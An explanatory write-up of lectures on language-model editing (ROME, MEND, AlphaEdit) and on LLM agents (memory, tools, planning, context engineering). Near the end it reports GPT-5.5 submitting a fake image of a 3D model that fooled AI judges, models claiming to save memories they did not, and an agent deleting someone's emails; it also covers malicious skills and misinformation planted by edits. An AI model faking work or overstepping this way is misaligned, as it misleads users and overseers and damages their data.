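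A tiny case shows how this works. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, with k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1). The old output is Wk\* = (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 1), and the denominator is 1. Multiplying the column (−1, 1) by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives a new matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a different C, whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1):

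| Key | Output before the edit | After, with C the identity | After, with the other C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

With the identity matrix, the edit works and the output for (0, 1) stays the same, but the output for (1, 1) changes to (0, 2) because that key overlaps with the edited one. In a real model, the key for another landmark might overlap with the Space Needle's in the same way, which would reduce locality.

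The other C results if the sample text contains the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1). The update then preserves the output for (1, 1) but damages the output for (0, 1), which never appeared in the sample. ROME can thus reduce the damage to common keys, but it cannot always prevent damage.

On 7,500 CounterFact records, ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer essentially every time, and 96.4% of the time on paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects, the model preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Fifteen volunteers found text from the ROME-edited model more consistent with the new fact than text from a model changed by constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

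Meng and colleagues warn that people could use such edits to plant misinformation. However, a rank-one change leaves a recognisable mark on the matrix, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

### Training a network to write the edit

Lee's last method is to train a second network, the editor, to produce the change. A network that outputs parameters for another network is called a hypernetwork. In Lee's diagram, the editor receives a question, the desired answer and the model's parameters θ, and outputs a change e to add to θ. After an edit that changes its answer for the president from Biden to Trump, the model should still answer that water is H₂O.

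Nobody knows the correct e for "How tall is Taipei 101?" and "508 metres", so the editor can't be trained to match it directly. Lee instead treats the editor and the edited model as one large network, with e as the output of a middle layer. The error is measured at the final output, by checking whether the edited model answers "508 metres" and whether its answer to an unrelated question has changed. Backpropagation carries this error back through the edited model to the editor, and training adjusts only the editor's weights. Once trained on many such cases, the editor needs only the new question and answer.

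Ordinary fine-tuning computes the gradient g, which shows how changing each parameter would affect the error. The editor can take g as input and turn it into a better-targeted e. But for a 1024×1024 matrix, g and e each contain about a million numbers, so a single layer connecting every input to every output would need 1024² × 1024² = 1024⁴ weights, or about 1.1 trillion. According to HackMD, Lee pointed out that this is more than the largest DeepSeek model has.

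*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with a method called MEND. If a layer computes Wu from an input u, and δ is the gradient of the error at the layer's output, then the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is δᵢuⱼ. The whole gradient matrix is therefore g = δuᵀ. The editor can take the two vectors, 2,048 numbers in all, and return two new vectors whose product is e. A full layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs needs about 4.2 million weights, roughly 260,000 times fewer than one that maps all of g to e, and MEND reduces the number further. For a text of several tokens, the gradient is a sum of such products, so MEND transforms each pair of vectors separately and adds up the results.

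In the original tests, MEND succeeded on 88% of edits to GPT-J's continuations of Wikipedia passages, compared with 80% for fine-tuning, and did less damage to the model's other predictions. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset, it reached 89% with the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, against 87% for fine-tuning. In one example of poor locality, an edit to the name of Mexico's president led a small T5 model to give the same name for the vice president.

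### Choosing between the routes

Zheng and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-J with 2,000 CounterFact records. The first two columns of results give the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The last gives the percentage in which it still preferred the right answer for a similar subject:

| Method | Edited question | Paraphrase | Similar subject |
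| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.9 | 96.4 | 11.9 |
| New fact in the prompt | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| MEND | 90.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 |

The fine-tuning row shows the problem Lee joked about. The edit nearly always works, but the new answer spreads to almost every similar subject. MEND's weak result is partly due to its editor's training data. When Meng and colleagues trained the editor on CounterFact itself, MEND's paraphrase score on GPT-2 XL rose to 97.0%, but its score on similar subjects fell to 5.5%.

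Of the three methods, only IKE works without access to the model's parameters. ROME needs that access but no training, while MEND needs up to a day of training and is then much faster than ROME. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that 10,000 edits to GPT-J took about 98 seconds with MEND and over 12 hours with ROME.

### How the methods held up

Later evidence weakens the reasoning behind ROME's first step. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each one at several different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with strong tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results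 raised this only to 94.8%.

Meng and colleagues had reported a good match between tracing and editing, but they compared averages over many facts. Both findings can be true, because the middle layers may be a good place to edit in general even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They still think tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, and it correctly identified the last token of the subject. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's models.

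ROME also fails Lee's reversal test because it stores the new value under the key for "Space Needle", and a question that begins with Taipei produces a different key. Meng and colleagues say that changing both directions takes two edits.

Portability is harder to judge. After GPT-2 XL was edited to say that the physicist Pierre Curie's field was medicine, it wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. The edit affected what the model wrote about related facts, but the model made up the details. This hardly matters when the new fact is false anyway, but it would matter a lot if the edit corrected an error.

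The scores turned out to be too high. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct models' wrong answers to questions, then checked the new answers the way one would check any chatbot's. The average success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5%, compared with about 96% on the usual tests. ROME reached 58.5% and MEND 33.3%.

Two features of the usual tests explain most of the gap. For the answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the test feeds the model each correct token before asking for the next one, so an early mistake can't affect later tokens. It also stops the model once the answer is long enough. One edited model, when allowed to continue, kept repeating Röntgen's name. When Yang and colleagues let a ROME-edited Llama 3 8B continue each answer to its natural end, success fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Some of these models had learned the fact and only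 failed to stop, so the figures make their fault look worse than it is. Others went on to contradict themselves or add false information.

Results are even worse after many edits in a row. After 1,000 successive edits with ROME, each of three models answered about 0.1% of the edited questions correctly. Yang and colleagues used a version of ROME that builds on Gupta and Anumanchipalli's *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) and repairs the original code's inconsistent handling of keys, so that fault cannot explain the result. The best of the six methods, a form of fine-tuning, averaged 40.5%. Yang and colleagues did not test IKE, but they say that such methods may do better on question answering.

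*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of overlapping keys by allowing only changes that have no effect on a set of protected keys, as in the last column of the 2×2 example, where (1, 1) does not change. The change Δ must satisfy ΔK₀ = 0, where the matrix K₀ holds the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. In practice, the method ignores directions that rarely appear in these keys, so the protection is only approximate.

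After 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edited questions and 94.2% on paraphrases, compared with 64.4% and 61.4% for ROME. Even ROME's 64.4% overstates its success, since a ruined model that chose at random between the old answer and the new would score 50%. On zsRE, ROME scored 2.0% and AlphaEdit 94.5%. AlphaEdit is clearly much better than ROME, but it scored 67.9% on similar subjects, well below the unedited model's 89.5%. These scores also come from the usual kind of test, and Yang and colleagues did not include AlphaEdit in their stricter one.

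Later work has also been more favorable to fine-tuning. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, attribute its poor reputation to researchers training a model fully on one fact before moving to the next. Going through all the facts repeatedly in small batches, as in normal training, worked much better. Combined with a better choice of which parameters to train, this method allowed 100,000 edits, and it also worked on models of up to 72 billion parameters, without loss of general ability. Lee's objection still applies to someone with a single fact to change, but it is much weaker for a company that can collect thousands of corrections and train on them together.

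### The model editing homework

National Taiwan University's *ML2025 Homework 8* (2025) gave six of its ten points to 15 questions on the papers behind ROME, MEND and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can make many edits at once. The other four points were for experiments on GPT-2 XL. Students received code that fine-tunes the model and had to complete the line that computes ROME's update, described in a hint as the outer product of two vectors.

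Each student then chose a fact to change and wrote five prompts to test the edit. In the assistants' example, Steve Jobs becomes the founder of Microsoft. The prompts are the original sentence, a paraphrase, a sentence about a similar subject (Mark Zuckerberg), the reversal ("Microsoft is founded by") and a portability question about which operating system Jobs's company released after Y2K. Finally, students used ROME on 10 and then 80 CounterFact facts, and MEMIT on the same 80, to see how well the methods handle more edits.

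An answer counts as correct if the model's continuation begins with the target. This is stricter than the usual tests because the model has to generate the whole target itself, but it still ignores any text after the target. For example, "Lionel Messi's nationality is China" passes even though the continuation then gives Messi a Chinese name.

The next year's version, National Taiwan University's *ML 2026 Spring HW6* (2026), kept the experiments and the model, then seven years old, and added a paper on WISE, a method that stores edits in a separate memory. In earlier tests by Yang and colleagues on Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE scored 99.8% under the customary scoring and 21.6% under theirs.

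## Making a language model work as an agent

Lee begins the lecture of 7 March 2025 with a disclaimer that people use the term "AI agent" in many senses. In Lee's slides, a model in ordinary use carries out the one instruction a person gives it, whereas an agent receives only a goal and finds the steps itself. To answer a research question, for example, an agent has to form a hypothesis, run an experiment, analyse the result and change its plan if the result is surprising.

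Lee made the distinction more clearly that autumn in *一堂課搞懂 Context Engineering 的概念* ("Understand the concept of context engineering in one class"). A program that marks homework by always checking relevance, giving a score and then checking the score is an "agentic workflow" because a person fixed its steps in advance.

### The agent loop

An agent has a goal, observes its surroundings and takes an action. The action changes the surroundings, so the agent gets a new observation and acts again. For AlphaGo, the goal is to win at Go, the observation is the board, and an action is a move, such as placing a stone at 5-5.

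AlphaGo learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its parameters to collect as much reward as possible. Lee objects that developers have to repeat this training for every task. A language model can instead receive the goal and the observation as text and output an action as text, which other software carries out. Each step adds to a single text (goal, observation 1, action 1, observation 2 and so on), and the model only has to predict what comes next. The agent therefore relies entirely on abilities the model already has.

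Lee sees two advantages in using a language model as an agent. It can write almost anything, including commands to other programs, while AlphaGo can only choose among the 19×19 points of the board. It can also use richer feedback. If an AI programmer's code fails to compile, a language model can read the error message, whereas reinforcement learning might give a reward of −1, and someone has to justify that number.

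The contrast has since become less clear. Lee's March 2026 slides include several methods that use reinforcement learning to make a language model a better agent, for instance by penalising it when its working history gets too long. But these methods start with a model that already has broad abilities, which AlphaGo lacked.

### Memory

An agent can adjust to feedback without training because the feedback becomes part of the text it reads. This gets harder as the text grows, since by the 10,000th observation the model would have to reread its whole history before every action. Lee compares this to hyperthymesia, a rare condition in which people remember nearly every day of their lives in detail.

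Lee's solution has three modules:

- **Read** picks out the past experiences relevant to the current problem. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the technique of searching a database and adding the results to the prompt, except that the database holds the agent's own past.
- **Write** decides what to record, so that trivia don't fill up the memory. The module can itself be a language model that gets the question "is this worth remembering?"
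- **Reflection** reorganises the records into more general thoughts, or into a graph of how things relate.

Lee tests the value of memory with *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark he co-authored. An agent answers a long series of questions and, after each one, learns only whether its answer was right. Its score is its accuracy over the whole series, so it benefits from learning early. The table gives average scores in per cent for three inexpensive models of the time. In the last row, the three models take turns answering and share one memory.

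| What the agent sees from its past | Medical diagnosis | Python programming | Questions on several documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 52.9 | 37.7 | 48.5 |
| Similar cases, with answers marked right or wrong | 54.0 | 35.5 | 52.6 |
| Similar cases it got right | 70.6 | 41.3 | 54.8 |
| Similar cases that any of the three models got right | 83.5 | 43.1 | 55.2 |

Memory helps much more in diagnosis than on other tasks, and remembering wrong answers mostly hurts performance. When Wu and colleagues gave agents only their past mistakes, labelled as mistakes, the agents sometimes performed worse than those with no memory. Lee's slide reads "Negative feedback is unhelpful," and in the autumn he compared the effect to telling someone not to think of a white bear.

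That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The diagnosis task has 49 possible answers, so learning that one is wrong still leaves 48. A compiler's error message is also negative feedback, but it indicates what to fix. Wu and colleagues left feedback in words for later work, and their result does not conflict with Lee's example of the AI programmer.

### Tools

A language model uses a tool as a function, so it needs information on how to call the tool but not on how the tool works inside. Common tools are search engines, Python and other AI models. For example, a text-only model can handle a recording by calling a speech model to transcribe the speech and identify the speaker's mood.

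Lee explains tool use with a simple text protocol, which is one of many possible ones:

1. In the instructions that precede the user's question, the developer asks the model to write any tool call between a pair of "tool" tags, and explains that the result will appear between a pair of "output" tags.
2. The developer also describes each tool. Here the only one is Temperature(location, time), with a sample call for Taipei.
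3. The user asks how warm Kaohsiung was at 2 p.m. on 10 March 2025. The model writes Temperature('高雄', '2025.03.10 14:00') between the tool tags. So far this is only text and cannot call anything.
4. The developer's program finds the tags, runs the function and adds the result, 32 °C, between the output tags.
5. The model continues the text by answering that it was 32 °C. The user sees only this sentence.

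Describing hundreds of tools would make the prompt very long. As with memory, Lee's solution is a module that selects the few relevant ones. A model can also write its own functions and save those that work. However, tools aren't always worth using. For example, most people can work out 3 × 4 faster than they can type it into a calculator.

### When the tool is wrong

Lee next replaced the 32 °C with false readings. When the tool returned 100 °C, the boiling point of water, OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini reported it as the temperature in Kaohsiung. When the tool returned 10,000 °C, the model repeated the figure but added that it was clearly unreasonable and might be a tool error. The model therefore had some judgement of its own, but it questioned only the more extreme reading.

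Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied this conflict in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, altered the answers in the source documents, and asked six models each question with and without the document. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. Ignoring documents altogether would lose useful corrections, because when GPT-4o was wrong and the document was right, it switched to the right answer in 90.3% of cases.

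Models were less likely to adopt a false value from a document when they were confident in their own answer or when the false value was far from it. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. It changed its answer when the document gave the correct figure, 30, or a false one, 45, but kept 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. Lee's example of the two temperatures follows the same pattern, which suggests that moderate errors are more dangerous than extreme ones.

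One remedy is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to its answers with and without the document, and keep the relatively more probable answer. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, although the model also wrongly kept its own answer more often (8.5% instead of 2.1%). The test contains far more errors than a normal search would return, and all six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current agent goes wrong.

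Lee also reports research in which models preferred AI-written text and articles with recent dates, while the stated source made no difference. A model can still give a wrong answer from correct documents if it misreads them or combines them incorrectly.

### Can a language model plan?

An agent can react to each observation as it comes, or write a plan first and follow it. Lee recommends writing a plan but expecting to change it, because a chess opponent may make an unexpected move or a pop-up advertisement may cover a web page. The model should therefore check after every observation whether the rest of the plan still makes sense.

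Lee's test of planning comes from *PlanBench* (2022). A blue block sits on an orange one, with a red and a yellow block beside them on the table, and the goal is to get the orange block onto the blue one. The agent can pick up a block from the table or from another block, and put it down on either. It has to lift the blue block off the orange one, put it on the table, then pick up the orange block and place it on the blue one.

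A model may have seen many such puzzles in training, so "mystery" versions keep the logic but replace the words. The operations become "attack" or "devour", and the goal might be to make object c "crave" object a. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports that, given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the ordinary puzzles but only 4.3% of the disguised ones. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, so much of GPT-4's success must have depended on familiar wording.

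OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did far better. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only 23.6% of ordinary puzzles that need at least 20 steps. When they made the goal impossible, o1-preview recognised this in 27% of cases and wrote out a full plan anyway in 54%. The conventional planner Fast Downward solved every puzzle in the main test in about a quarter of a second each. If someone can state a problem formally, it may be cheaper to have the language model translate it for such a planner to solve.

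Travel planning problems are harder to state formally. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three to seven days, with limits on budget, rooms, food or transport. The agent had to search a database of about four million records for flights, hotels and restaurants. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan for 0.6% of the test requests, and for 4.4% when it was given the necessary information and only had to plan.

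The low scores partly reflect strict marking, because one broken rule fails the whole plan. In the easier setting, GPT-4 met 80.6% of the common-sense requirements when they were counted separately, but only 15.2% of its plans met all of them. But agents also made basic mistakes, such as repeating searches with the wrong year and using the same flight number for both the outward and return flights.

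### Searching without ordering the pizza

An agent can plan better by trying several actions and seeing where each leads. The possibilities form a tree that quickly becomes too large, so Lee suggests having the model evaluate at each point whether success is still possible and abandoning branches that look hopeless.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) did this on copies of real websites. GPT-4o judged each page 20 times, scoring it 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 for failure. The agent always continued from the page with the highest average score, trying up to five actions there. Search raised the success rate on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks involving images, from 18.9% to 26.4%. On a sample of 200 tasks, the success rate was 37.0% with GPT-4o as the judge and 43.5% with a perfect judge, so bad judgements explain only part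 of the remaining failures.

Koh and colleagues backed out of a bad branch by resetting the website and replaying the earlier actions. A real site can't be reset this way. In Lee's example, an agent orders a pizza, then decides that a boxed lunch would have been better, but the restaurant won't cancel the order. Trial and error therefore works badly for purchases, though it works well for code, where one can undo a change.

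The agent can avoid this by simulating actions before taking them. It needs a "world model", which predicts what each action would lead to, and Lee asks whether the language model itself could serve as one. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, had GPT-4o describe how a page would change after each possible click, then score the predicted results. The agent carried out only the action with the best score. On VisualWebArena this succeeded in 23.6% of tasks, compared with 17.6% for an agent that reacted without simulating and 26.2% for tree search with real actions. A shopping task took about three minutes, compared with 13 for tree search.

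The method also worked on live websites, where success on one set of tasks rose from 26% to 37%. But a wrong prediction can still lead the agent to do something unwanted, such as ordering a pizza. Looking one step ahead worked best, perhaps because errors build up when the model predicts pages from other predicted pages. Developers can also train models to predict consequences. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), one training example from TravelPlanner pairs the choice of a flight with its effect on the budget: $474 spent and $1,226 left.

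### Overthinking

Reasoning models already do something like this when they consider actions and their likely results before answering. Lee warns that they can deliberate too much. When asked only for the next step in the block puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 1,500 characters before concluding that it should lift the blue block.

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) define overthinking in *The Danger of Overthinking* as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking feedback from the environment. In 4,018 attempts at software tasks, they saw agents plan endlessly, issue several dependent actions without waiting for results, or give up because they predicted failure. Attempts with more overthinking succeeded less often. This correlation alone doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures, since hard tasks may cause both.

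Their cost comparison is more useful. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of the tasks at high reasoning effort, for $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort, for $400. Running it twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with less overthinking gave 27.3% for $800. Picking one of the two at random would have given about 21%, so the overthinking score helps identify good attempts. High effort still gave the best result, so more reasoning did help.

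### Agents in late 2026

The scores in the lecture are now out of date. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index*, introduced in October 2025, gives agents 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural designs and animations, and measures how often a reasonable client would accept the result. According to the Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), the projects took human professionals 28.9 hours on average. The best score was 2.5% at launch and 16.1% by July 2026. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for that model, which came out in November.

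The rise comes from changes in how the agents were run as well as from better models. For the July results, the evaluators added a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes, and they allowed spending of up to $150 per project on the leading model. Agents still fail more than half of the projects, though these are much larger jobs than planning a week's holiday.

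Misplaced trust remains a problem in newer models. When the evaluators tried AI judges in place of people, the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake image of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model itself.

Long reasoning has also become normal for the most capable models. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads a widely used index of model ability but averages 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Lee's warning now applies more to time and cost than to success. Researchers have moved on to travel-planning tests such as *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), in which an agent must also draw out unstated preferences and recognise requests it cannot fulfil.

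### What Lee's later lectures added

The autumn 2025 lecture treated memory as part of the broader problem of context engineering, which means managing all the text the model reads. An agent's context includes instructions, past conversation, tool results and the model's own reasoning. Models often use very long contexts badly, even when the text fits, so context engineering includes removing text the model no longer needs.

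Besides selecting material, an agent can compress it. Booking a restaurant may take dozens of mouse movements and clicks, but afterwards the agent needs only the restaurant, the time and the number of guests. It can save the other details in a file in case they matter later. However, compression can lose essential information. Lee's March 2026 slides describe ACON, a method that compares cases where the agent failed after compression with cases where it succeeded using the full history, then uses the comparison to rewrite the instructions for summarising. In one case, the new instructions included preserving login details.

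Dividing the work has a similar effect. A lead agent organising a trip can have one sub-agent book the restaurant and another book the hotel, and each reports back only that the booking is done. In the OpenClaw lecture, Lee points out that sub-agents could also create their own sub-agents and keep passing the work on without any of them doing it. The software prevents this by not giving sub-agents the tool for creating others.

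OpenClaw also uses skills, which are text files that describe how to do a recurring job. The skill for making a video covers writing the script, making the slides, recording the voice and checking the recording with speech recognition. The model gets a short list of skills and opens a skill's file only when the task requires it. It can also write new skills or get them from other users, but skills from other users are risky. The security firm Koi Security found that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious.

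Memory in OpenClaw is also a set of text files. Lee warns that a model may write that it will remember something without calling the tool that edits the file, in which case nothing is saved. A timer can prompt the agent at intervals to continue its work, so it may act while nobody is watching. Lee mentions a case in which an agent deleted someone's emails. He advises running agents on a separate or freshly wiped computer, without one's usual passwords. He also recommends having ordinary software ask for approval before a command runs, because such a check has no intelligence and therefore makes no exceptions.
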